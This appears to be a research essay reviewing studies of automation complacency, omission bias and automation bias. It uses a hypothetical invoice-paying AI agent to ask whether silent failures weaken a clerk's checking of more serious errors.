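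Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called a general version of this problem the hot stove effect. People avoid an option they think is bad, so they never find out if they were wrong, whereas they keep choosing an option they overrate until experience corrects them. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to people who still choose the disfavoured option, but less often.

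For the clerk, the option is checking. A clerk who overvalues it will learn otherwise by continuing to check and finding little, but one who undervalues it will stop and not discover what the checks would have found. Switching to spot checks slows learning but doesn't end it. A clerk who checks one payment in twenty will find, on average, one wrong payment for every 20,000 the agent makes, even if no check misses an error.

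A clerk who has stopped checking still learns of some wrong payments, mainly when an unpaid supplier complains. The clerk may therefore conclude that the agent's only fault is paying late.

### When nobody notices the missing work

Silent inaction could affect a user's decision to keep checking in three ways. If nobody notices it, the agent's record still looks clean. If the user notices it, they believe the agent fails more often and may check more. If it happens repeatedly, the user may learn to check only that the agent has produced something.

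Suppose the agent skips one invoice in 50, or about four out of 181. If the clerk noticed all four and took them as a sign that the agent is unreliable in general, the believed failure rate would be about 2.5%, five times the threshold, and the clerk would keep checking. If the clerk noticed none of them, the believed rate would fall to just under 0.5% and the clerk would stop checking.

People have particular trouble learning from the absence of something. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and it occurs in other animals too. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, trained pigeons to peck a lit key for food. For seven birds, a small white square appeared on the key when food was available, while for another seven the square was normally there and disappeared at those times. Both signals predicted food equally well, but by the fourth day all seven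 birds in the first group had learned the signal to a high standard, compared with only one in the second.

Students have similar difficulty in a class exercise described in Tufts University's *Concepts*. They have to work out which of two number patterns is correct, with feedback after each guess. Most find the rule within ten trials when the correct pattern has a distinguishing feature, but almost nobody finds it within 20 when the correct pattern lacks that feature.

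The effect also appears when people weigh evidence. In *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013) showed 126 participants a card with some letters printed on it and others missing, and asked which of two decks it probably came from. The printed letters suggested one deck and the missing letters suggested the other. Participants relied mainly on the letters they could see, even when told how often each letter was missing from the cards in each deck.

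The clerk's task is harder in one respect, because Cherubini and colleagues told participants which letters were missing, whereas a summary doesn't list the invoices it leaves out. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* explains that to conclude something is absent, people have to assume they would have detected it if it had been there. The clerk can infer that an invoice is missing only by knowing that it was due and that the summary would have shown it.

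Hearst and Wolff note that people detect additions better than deletions under many conditions, but not all. Cherubini and colleagues found one earlier study that tested the effect directly in people weighing hypotheses. In that study, physicians making real diagnoses did not significantly undervalue absent symptoms. The study includes the caveat that the absent symptoms may have coincided with other symptoms that were present. The physicians may also have done well because they knew which symptoms to expect. A clerk who knows that a supplier bills on the first of every month may notice a missing invoice for the same reason.

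Participants in *Click Or Skip* gave up checking within a few rounds, although the feature-positive effect might seem to predict more checking. Under that effect, people learn poorly from absences, such as the absence of errors in a clean check, so they should be slow to conclude that an agent is safe. A likely reason they stopped anyway is that even a clean check takes effort, which users notice every time.

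### When the user finds out

A user who discovers skipped work has a reason to trust the agent less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which people bid money to use an AI tool that generates diagrams. The average bid was $0.27 among those who had seen the tool make one error, $0.24 among those who had seen three, and $0.21 among those who had seen five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, so users may lose no more trust in an agent that fails at a simple task, such as opening an invoice, than in one that fails at a difficult task.

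Those bids measure willingness to use a tool, and people can use a tool less without checking it more. The clerk may have no choice about using the agent. Experiments with alarms that miss faults come closer to testing how people's checking changes.

Frequent discoveries could keep a user checking for another reason, which counts against the hypothesis. Roth and colleagues found that people check too much when most checks pay off, even if checking loses money on average. If one check in ten turns up a skipped invoice, a user who remembers nine checks has a 61% chance of remembering at least one that found something, compared with less than 1% if the only errors are wrong payments, at a rate of one in 1,000. Common, minor failures would then make checking feel worthwhile, and the clerk would still be checking when a serious error occurred.

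This helps only if the same check can find both inaction and wrong action. Comparing each invoice with its payment record might reveal both a skipped invoice and a payment to the wrong bank account. Comparing the number of emails with the number of lines in the summary reveals the skipped invoice but not the wrong account.

Any increase in checking may also take time to appear. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a pattern that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev found in people's repeated choices. For a few rounds after a rare event, people behave as though it has become less likely, with the low point usually three rounds later. Their sensitivity then rises to a peak about 12 to 15 rounds after the event, and fades again. If the clerk followed this pattern with one round a night, checking would be lower three nights after an error and higher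 two weeks after it. That timetable is not reliable, since the rounds in such experiments usually follow one another quickly, but it shows how a short study could lead to the wrong conclusion.

The user also learns something about *L* from the discovery. People often judge harm from inaction more leniently than the same harm from action, which is called omission bias. In Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, 57 students read about a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it himself, and the opponent falls ill in both versions. In this and similar cases, participants often rated the omission as less immoral, and those who did tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes.

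*Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, found the same effect when different people judged the action and the omission. In Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias*, when an act and an omission both led to the worse outcome, participants always considered the act worse. The difference shrank or reversed when both led to the better outcome.

One explanation from Spranca and colleagues is that an omission usually has some other obvious cause. The skipped invoice fits this well, since the supplier sent a link when everyone else sends attachments. A clerk who blames the supplier may not count the skipped invoice as the agent's failure. In that case, the clerk won't raise their estimate of how often the agent fails or of how much its failures cost.

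Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenge one of the best-known applications of research on omission bias, the claim that it explains why some parents refuse vaccines whose benefits outweigh their risks. *The omission strategy* argues that researchers have wrongly treated two tendencies as one bias. People condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions, and they may choose omissions because they expect others to judge them this way. Only the first tendency bears directly on how a clerk judges an agent, but the second may affect how the clerk behaves, because failing to check a payment will probably attract less blame than approving a wrong one.

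It is also doubtful that moral judgements of people apply to software. The clerk's estimate of *L* is about money, and a late fee is the same whoever is to blame. Experienced users gave lower severity ratings in the survey by Mittal and colleagues, but this doesn't resolve the question because they were not rating the same failures as everyone else.

Even if omission bias applies to agents, it could work against the hypothesis. A clerk who sees skipping an invoice and paying the wrong supplier as very different failures has less reason to infer from low-cost skips that wrong payments also cost little. Quiet failures can lower the clerk's estimate of *L* only if the clerk groups the two together, as in the average of $524.

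### When users check only that something arrived

Repeated inaction might change what users check instead of how often. This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect.

Suppose every failure the clerk has discovered was a missing summary or one that was too short. The cheapest check that would have caught them all is a glance to confirm that the summary has arrived and is about the usual length. Say the glance costs 10 cents, something is missing one night in ten, the glance finds it nine times in ten, and finding it saves a $25 late fee. The glance then saves an average of $2.25 a night in late fees, and the clerk will keep seeing it work. But it has almost no chance of finding a payment to the wrong supplier. If it replaces the $2 check of bank details, the clerk still checks every morning and feels as careful as before, but has almost no protection against the more expensive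 error.

People who work with AI take shortcuts when they check its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dissanayake and colleagues heard from users who kept prompting an AI and approving its actions but looked only at whether the final result worked. The researchers concluded that how much a user interacts with an AI is not, by itself, evidence of effective oversight.

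Neither source shows that earlier silent failures caused these habits. Looking only at the tests is quick, so a developer might do that even with an agent that had never stalled. Discovering missing work could also lead users to check more, like a clerk who finds one skipped invoice and starts reading everything more closely.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. One group of clerks would work with an agent that sometimes skips invoices silently, a second with an agent that skips them equally often but reports it, and a third with an agent that never skips any. Later, all three agents would make the same wrong payment, and the researchers would record which documents each clerk had opened. If the conjecture is right, clerks in the first group would look at the summary at least as often as the others but open the bank details less often.

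## Monitoring experiments in simulated cockpits

The closest existing experiments to this one come from aviation research. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and the system occasionally failed without warning. Researchers varied how often it failed and counted how many failures the volunteers caught. The results are the best-known evidence that people stop watching automation that usually works. They also led to a long debate about whether calling such people complacent explains their behavior.

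### Two failures in ten minutes, or seven

The simulation, called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, gives participants three jobs. They steer with a joystick to keep the aircraft inside a rectangle, pump fuel from supply tanks into the main tanks, and watch four gauges for abnormal readings. The automation normally resets an abnormal gauge. When it doesn't, the participant has to notice and correct the gauge by hand. The automation's failures are therefore silent inaction, and a participant who misses one makes an omission error.

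Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments, each person over four 30-minute sessions. For some participants the automation corrected the same share of malfunctions throughout, and for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. Bagheri and Jamieson later repeated the main experiment with 24 people, copying the original as closely as they could. Their paper appears in the proceedings *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004). In their version, 16 malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch the ones the automation did not correct.

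| Automation | Malfunctions it corrected | Left for the participant every ten minutes | Left over two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 2 | 24 |
| Constant, low reliability | 56.25% | 7 | 84 |
| Variable | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | 54 |

In the 1993 experiment, participants with variable automation caught 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for participants with constant automation. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

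The rarity of failures can't explain this gap, even though rare events are harder to catch. Participants with constant, low-reliability automation had more failures to catch than those with variable automation, and still caught a much smaller share. The difference seemed to depend on whether the reliability changed. Perhaps ten minutes of low reliability made people check the gauges more, and the habit lasted into the ten minutes of high reliability that followed. If so, deliberately varying an automatic system's reliability might keep people alert, but it would mean letting the system fail more often at times.

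The 1993 experiment found no significant difference between constant high and constant low reliability, which does not fit the hypothesis well. If both groups caught about a third of the failures, each participant caught about 28 in two hours with low-reliability automation and about eight with high-reliability automation. Catching more than three times as many failures did not detectably change how watchful participants were.

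In the replication, however, participants with constant, low-reliability automation caught failures about as well as those with variable automation, and only the constant, high-reliability group did badly. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that some detail of their procedure differed from the original. With six people in each group, chance could also have played a part. Still, neither experiment found what the second claim of the hypothesis predicts, that people watch less when silent failures are frequent than when they are rare.

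### Where the attention went

The participants who missed the most failures were busy steering and managing fuel, although the word "complacency" suggests someone sitting back with nothing to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues had people only watch the gauges, they detected nearly every failure, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Watching gauges that mostly correct themselves is surely duller than flying, so these people should have missed more failures if boredom or idle trust were the cause.

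A better explanation is that people moved their attention to the jobs that needed it. When a participant neglects the joystick, the aircraft drifts visibly out of its rectangle, but neglecting a gauge has no visible result. In the replication, a gauge that the participant had missed went back to normal after ten seconds, and nobody told the participant. People could therefore look at the gauges less and less without learning that they had missed anything.

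*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of studies. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

Young and Stanton's rival theory, in *Attention and automation*, is that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when their workload falls, leaving less available when something goes wrong. This may well apply to a driver whose car does most of the driving, but it fits the gauge experiments poorly, because the people with the fewest jobs monitored best.

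The effect doesn't require an attitude such as overconfidence either. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, built a computer model of human performance from a network of simple connected units. It reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity, and periodically returning control to the person. The model suggests that ordinary learning could produce the misses, though it can't prove that people work the same way.

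Bagheri and Jamieson found no significant differences between the groups in steering or fuel management, which the attention explanation does not fully account for. If people shifted attention from the gauges to flying, they should have flown better. Extra attention to steering may not help much once someone is already doing it well, or the groups may have been too small to show an improvement.

### When the automation fails only once or twice

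Even the most reliable automation in these experiments failed every five minutes, far more often than a firm would tolerate from an agent that pays invoices. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, which is closer to real conditions. People who also had to fly were less likely to catch the failure than people who only monitored the gauges. Those who were flying also did worse when the failure came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

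An earlier experiment found almost no effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had a computer aid that pointed out these pairs. The aid missed two pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

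With 20 students in each group and two conflicts per student, each group had 40 chances to catch a conflict that the aid missed. The students with the aid caught 35, and those who had worked without any aid caught 36 of the same 40. All nine misses came in the last half hour, when both groups reported being more tired and bored than at the start.

The first time the aid failed, students using it took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the conflict it missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for students without the aid. By the second failure, the difference was only about two seconds and no longer significant. The researchers had expected students to rely on the aid more as the session went on. One failure may have been enough to teach them to keep looking, but the study can't show this because it had no group whose aid failed only at the end.

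Differences in design could explain why these students did so much better than the participants in 1993. A conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a student could look away for a minute and still catch it. Thackray and Touchstone also told the students with the aid that backing it up was an important part of their task. They thought this instruction might have kept the students motivated, since students in their earlier studies had tended to treat the simulation like real air traffic control.

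The students also had another reason to check the altitudes. Three Xs sometimes replaced an aircraft's altitude, and students in both groups had to find these without help. Searching for the Xs meant reading the same altitudes that would reveal a conflict. In the cockpit simulation, by contrast, steering and managing fuel drew people's eyes away from the gauges. This suggests that other work harms monitoring less, and may even help it, when it requires people to look at the same information.

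For the invoice clerk, that might mean a task such as coding each payment to a budget, which requires opening the purchase order. The clerk might then notice the wrong supplier, whereas answering the phone would not help them notice it.

### What the eye tracker added

The researchers in 1993 only watched participants' eyes informally on video, and saw no clear difference between the groups. Bagheri and Jamieson used an eye tracker that recorded where each person was looking 30 times a second. After each session, they also asked participants how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in doing each task.

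Participants with constant, high-reliability automation went longer between looks at the gauges than the other groups did. In general, the longer the gap between looks, the fewer failures people caught (a correlation of −0.57). The constant, high-reliability group's gaps grew during the first half hour, as a theory of growing complacency predicts, but then shrank towards those of the other groups.

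Trust did not explain the difference either. The group that caught the fewest failures reported about as much trust in the automation as the others. It also tended to be the least confident in its own monitoring, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. These participants knew that the automation was imperfect, saw few failures, and may have suspected that they were missing some. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the gaze, trust and confidence data appeared to contradict the idea that this group was complacent.

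The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The test for differences in trust had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, and participants with higher trust tended to go longer between looks and catch fewer failures. The argument from shrinking gaps also depends on one group changing over time differently from the others, but that difference was not statistically significant. The eye-tracking data do show that the group looked at the gauges less often, which the detection rates alone could not have shown.

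### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a concept that sounds scientific but isn't. They argued that the word relabels the problem without breaking it into parts that researchers can measure. If complacency is given as the reason a pilot missed a warning, and the missed warning is the only evidence of complacency, the explanation is circular and no observation could prove it wrong. They also objected that people apply such concepts to situations the concepts were never meant to cover. They recommended studying what people do rather than uncertain states of mind. Dekker had made a related criticism with Woods in 2002.

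Some research is open to this objection. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people without pilot training on a similar simulation, and defined automation-induced complacency as "inability to detect an automation malfunction". By that definition, everyone who misses a failure is complacent, whatever they were doing at the time.

Moray and Inagaki raised a more precise objection in 2000. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They pointed out that even someone who monitors perfectly will miss some failures, because a person with several tasks can't look at everything all the time. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency until researchers have worked out how often the person should have been looking.

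Suppose a faulty gauge stays abnormal for ten seconds, and a participant looks at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises a fault immediately. Looking every ten seconds catches every fault, every 20 seconds catches half, and every 30 seconds catches a third, which is also the detection rate of the constant-reliability groups in 1993. The detection rate doesn't show whether looking every 30 seconds is negligent or the best use of the participant's time, because that depends on how serious a missed fault is and how much the steering suffers during each look.

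Likewise, a manager who knew only that the invoice clerk had missed a wrong payment couldn't tell whether checking had still been worthwhile.

Researchers have tried to supply the missing standard for the cockpit simulation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model that calculates the best way to divide attention among the tasks and the penalty for departing from it. In the model, the best strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. The clerk's threshold, by contrast, depends on reliability, because a lower error rate makes each check less valuable. But if a glance at the gauges takes so little effort that it is worthwhile at either level of reliability, the best interval might depend mainly on how long a fault stays visible.

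In data from earlier experiments, the model rated monitoring as more "expensive" among participants whose automation had constant, high reliability than among the others. By Moray and Inagaki's own standard, this group probably did monitor too little. This conclusion depends on the costs assumed in the model, and participants may have had different priorities.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker, Woods and Hollnagel by defending three related concepts: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. They argued that researchers can measure each through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, that each is distinct from performance, and that theories about them can be proved wrong. Complacency is not among them, so the reply answers the general charge about folk models better than the charge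 about complacency.

The replication gives some support to both sides. Bagheri and Jamieson measured trust separately from detection. The obvious prediction, that the worst monitors would trust the automation most, failed, which shows that the idea of complacency can be falsified. But they could run this test only because they had stopped treating missed failures as proof of complacency, which is what the critics wanted. Someone studying the invoice clerk should likewise record which documents the clerk opens and compare that with how many were worth opening.

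### From the gauges to the morning summary

Unlike these participants, the clerk who reads an agent's summary the next morning spends only five minutes on a list, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on continuous watching hardly matters. Sharpe's research on lifeguards, described in the University of Chichester's *Human attention has natural limits*, found a similar decline in attention after 10 to 30 minutes, regardless of experience.

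The evidence also lasts longer. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas the record of a wrong payment is still in the ledger a month later. The clerk will miss it by not opening the bank details or not comparing them with the purchase order, rather than by looking at the wrong moment. The clerk still faces a deadline, though a much less visible one, because the money becomes harder to recover as time passes.

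Failure rates also differ greatly. The most reliable automation in the cockpit experiments left one malfunction in eight uncorrected. If an agent makes forty payments a night and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong supplier, the clerk can expect a wrong payment about once every 25 nights. The single-failure experiment suggests that people still miss rare failures, but its participants knew they were in an experiment and waited at most half an hour. A clerk doing an ordinary job may wait months for a failure.

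Two hours is also too short to show what a habit will look like after a year. In the replication, the gaps between looks first grew and then shrank within that time, so the first 30 minutes alone would have suggested that monitoring would keep getting worse. Counting failures over only a few shifts could mislead a firm about its clerk in the same way.

The competition between tasks carries over much better. A firm buys an agent so that its clerk can do other work. That work has deadlines and people asking for it, while nothing prompts anyone to check a payment. The clerk is in the same position as the participant with the joystick. If the gauge results hold for office work, giving the clerk half an hour with no other duties may improve checking more than telling the clerk to be careful. The lack of feedback carries over too, since the clerk, like the participants, may never learn of a miss.

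How much of the job the agent takes over may matter as well. A presentation hosted by NASA summarizes the argument that a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and causes greater problems when it fails. Researchers still dispute how well this holds for trained operators in realistic work. If it holds, a clerk whose agent pays invoices on its own will cope worse with a failure than one whose agent only drafts them.

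None of these experiments tests the central step in the hypothesis. The failures that people met early in a session were the same kind as those they missed later, either a gauge that nobody reset or a conflict that the aid didn't point out. The automation never pumped fuel into the wrong tank or sent an aircraft to the wrong altitude. The results therefore can't show whether someone who is used to skipped invoices becomes more likely to miss a payment to the wrong supplier.

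## Errors people make when an automated aid is silent or wrong

In the flight-task study in Skitka's report to NASA, the automated aid sometimes failed to announce an event and sometimes gave wrong instructions. The study therefore shows how the same people coped with each kind of failure.

### Six missing prompts and six wrong ones

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges. They had to press a gauge's button if it entered its red zone, or a reset button if three gauges did so together. Each student faced 100 of these map and gauge events.

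Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It announced 88 events correctly, missed six, and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not completely reliable but told them that the gauges and map always were, so the students knew to believe a gauge over the aid if the two disagreed.

| | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
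|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with wrong instructions | 2.08 | About 6 (inferred from the total) |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the same results as error rates: 41% when the aid gave no prompt, compared with 3% for students without the aid, and 65% when its prompt was wrong.

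Wrong instructions caused more errors than silence, even though they should have been easier to catch. A student had to keep watching the gauges and map to catch an unannounced event, but one glance could expose a wrong instruction, because it came at a known moment and told the student where to look. The scoring may explain part of the difference. The researchers counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button, which makes errors after silence look rarer.

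Overall, the aid helped. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. But if a mistake on one of those twelve events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid.

Too much trust does not obviously explain the errors, because the students in the flight task thought that the aid missed about 19% of events and gave wrong instructions about 18% of the time. The true figure was 6% for each. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites other research in which people also underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect and its errors stood out. Despite their low estimates, the students followed most of the wrong instructions. A clerk who says that the invoice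 agent often makes mistakes may likewise approve its payments without checking them.

Students with higher estimates of how often the aid gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka describes this relationship the other way round in her text, but the correlations in her table are negative.) Noticing wrong instructions may have made students more careful, or students who were already careful may have noticed more of them. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors.

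Students with the aid also did not use the attention it saved to steer better, since their tracking was not significantly different from that of students without it. A follow-up with 96 crews of one or two students, all with the aid, again found more errors after wrong instructions (3.25 out of six) than after missing prompts (1.85).

### Whether people overlook the evidence or discount it

A student who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Putting the gauge reading next to the instruction should help people who don't look, but it won't help those who look and still trust the aid over the gauge.

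Skitka tested this with written scenarios that gave people both pieces of information. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied how reliable the computer and the gauges were (50%, 80% or 90%) and how far the nearest airport was.

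The average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. There was also no general preference for the computer in similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that students in the flight task had failed to look at the other evidence, rather than looking at it and discounting it.

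This evidence is indirect, because the students in the scenarios knew the exact reliability of each source and had nothing else to do. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the question more directly with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid proposed a diagnosis. The students had to click on each reading to see it, so the computer recorded which readings they had checked before accepting the diagnosis.

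At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis and 11 students followed it. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but when the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it.

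Eleven cases are too few for reliable percentages, but they suggest that people rarely overrule contrary evidence knowingly. They also show that a log of opened documents can't fully measure how well a clerk checks, because it could record that the clerk opened a supplier's bank details but not whether the clerk compared them with anything.

Making the evidence easier to see seems to help. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that gave perfect advice on avoiding collisions, until it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to another. This first failure harmed performance much less among the half whose display showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side.

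Alberdi (2009) questions whether complacency is the main reason people miss what an aid fails to highlight. An experienced radar operator may miss an unmarked target that they would have found without the aid. One possible reason is that the aid's marks change where the operator looks, even if they are trying just as hard.

### Advice to act and advice to do nothing

In the flight task, the aid's wrong instructions were to take an action, while the gauges usually indicated that students should do nothing or something different. The students might therefore have followed the instructions because they preferred to act, regardless of the source. Skitka tested this in the car and reactor scenarios by varying whether the computer or the gauges indicated that action was needed.

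In the reactor scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear plant. For half of them, the computer reported overheating and recommended an emergency shutdown, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating and the computer reported that everything was fine, even after a manual request to check again. The average scores imply that students chose to shut down nearly as often when the warning came from the computer (68% of cases) as when it came from the gauges (69%).

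An automated report that all was well therefore did little to persuade students who already knew about a warning from another source. This suggests that silence causes harm earlier, by giving people no reason to look for the warning. The clerk would probably investigate after seeing a supplier's email about an unpaid invoice next to the agent's report of a successful night, but on an ordinary morning the clerk sees only the report.

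Skitka called the tendency to shut down an action bias, but it could also be caution. Shutting down a reactor that might be overheating is the safer choice, and the tendency was stronger when a mistake could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, 69 students had to decide whether to pull over because of a possible engine fault. They favoured stopping in a safe neighbourhood but had no significant preference in a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky.

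This matters for the invoice agent because paying is usually riskier than waiting. The clerk will tend to approve a doubtful payment if people prefer to act, and to hold it if they prefer caution. The scenarios can't show which is more likely, and they apply only if the clerk has noticed a reason for doubt.

### When a perfect aid disappears or gives wrong advice

The aid in the flight task failed throughout the session. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants ran a simulated process-control system and diagnosed its faults. Two groups first got used to an aid that gave correct advice. After several trials, the aid disappeared for one of these groups and gave wrong advice to the other. A third group never had an aid.

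While the aid was correct, participants diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with less work. When it disappeared, they became slower and modestly less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Each group was experiencing its first failure, so neither had learned to expect one.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same method with 49 participants, who each experienced both failures. When the aid's advice was correct, an average of 89% of the repairs they ordered were right. This fell to 17% when the aid first gave wrong advice, and was 66% when the aid was missing in the next block. Because everyone got the wrong advice first, they may have been more alert by the time the aid disappeared, which would exaggerate the difference between the two failures.

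Wrong advice probably did more damage than a missing aid because it looked the same as correct advice, so participants had no reason to change what they were doing. When the aid was missing, they saw that they had no diagnosis and took more steps to find one themselves. Participants who did the task in the late afternoon took no more steps with wrong advice than with correct advice.

Acting on wrong advice also wastes time. In this kind of simulation, a repair takes 60 seconds, and a wrong one leaves the original fault in place. The oxygen or nitrogen level stayed outside its safe range for an average of 177 seconds after wrong advice, compared with 130 seconds when the aid was missing and 85 when it was correct. Similarly, a firm that pays the wrong recipient has to recover the money and still owes the right supplier.

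But a master alarm turned red at every fault in this experiment, so even when the aid was missing, participants knew that something was wrong and that they had to deal with it themselves. The missing aid was therefore not silent in the sense the hypothesis requires. Their position was like the clerk's on Thursday, when the agent stopped and reported which invoices it hadn't started. The skipped invoice on Monday is closer to an unannounced event in the flight task, where nothing drew students' attention to the problem.

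More checking didn't always help. In Clegg and colleagues' study, participants who did the task at five in the morning checked more thoroughly than the afternoon group when the advice was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate. Perhaps they didn't understand the readings well enough. They had spent 30 to 40 minutes learning the simulation, whereas Reichenbach and colleagues' students had practised for about four hours, passed a test, and been warned to cross-check every diagnosis. When those students first met a wrong diagnosis, only 20.4% followed it. The two studies measured errors differently, but the contrast suggests that a person has to know how to do the work to benefit from checking it, which would be a problem for a clerk who no longer matches invoices by hand.

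Another experiment Wickens describes supports the idea that failures do more harm when the automation does more of the job. People controlled a simulated robotic arm after several hours of practice with perfect automation. On the seventh trial, the system received the wrong coordinates, so its route led into a table. People who had a full autopilot did worse on this trial than people who moved the arm themselves with only a guidance line.

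### Professional pilots

Training and experience don't remove these errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. In one scenario, the automation falsely indicated an engine fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that pilots who shut down the engine justified this by "remembering" other indicators of a fire that had not been present.

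Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse because pilots see what they expect to see. The three students who reported a normal nitrogen flow made a similar mistake. A clerk who says the bank details matched may therefore be sincere but wrong, so a firm investigating a misdirected payment shouldn't rely on the clerk's memory of checking them.

In a later study that Mosier describes, pilots who saw conflicting information took longer, checked more information, and double-checked it more often. But under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed less accurately. So professionals respond to contradictions if they notice them and have time to investigate.

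### Recent studies of AI advice

People don't always defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

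Participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, which may explain why these rates are much lower than the 65% in the flight task. They had their own answer to compare with the advice, whereas the students in the flight task could press the suggested button without forming a view of their own. The invoice clerk is in the same position as the students, because the agent has matched the invoice before the clerk looks at it. The experiment couldn't test responses to silence, because participants always saw advice before they had a chance to correct anything.

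The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. A clerk would probably also query fewer wrong payments if accepting a payment took one click and querying it meant filling in a form.

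Laboratory studies may exaggerate how often people defer to AI at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find it under those conditions found much weaker evidence. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers may have wanted to finish quickly. A clerk who knows the suppliers and may have to answer for a lost €14,000 has more reason to check, though the pilots had good reason to check too.

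### What people learn from an earlier failure

These experiments support one part of the hypothesis, that people often accept a wrong output from an aid that has usually been right. They don't show that earlier silent failures made people accept it. Wickens and colleagues' aid had worked perfectly until it gave the wrong output. Skitka's students encountered missing prompts and wrong instructions in the same sessions, and no comparison group received only wrong instructions.

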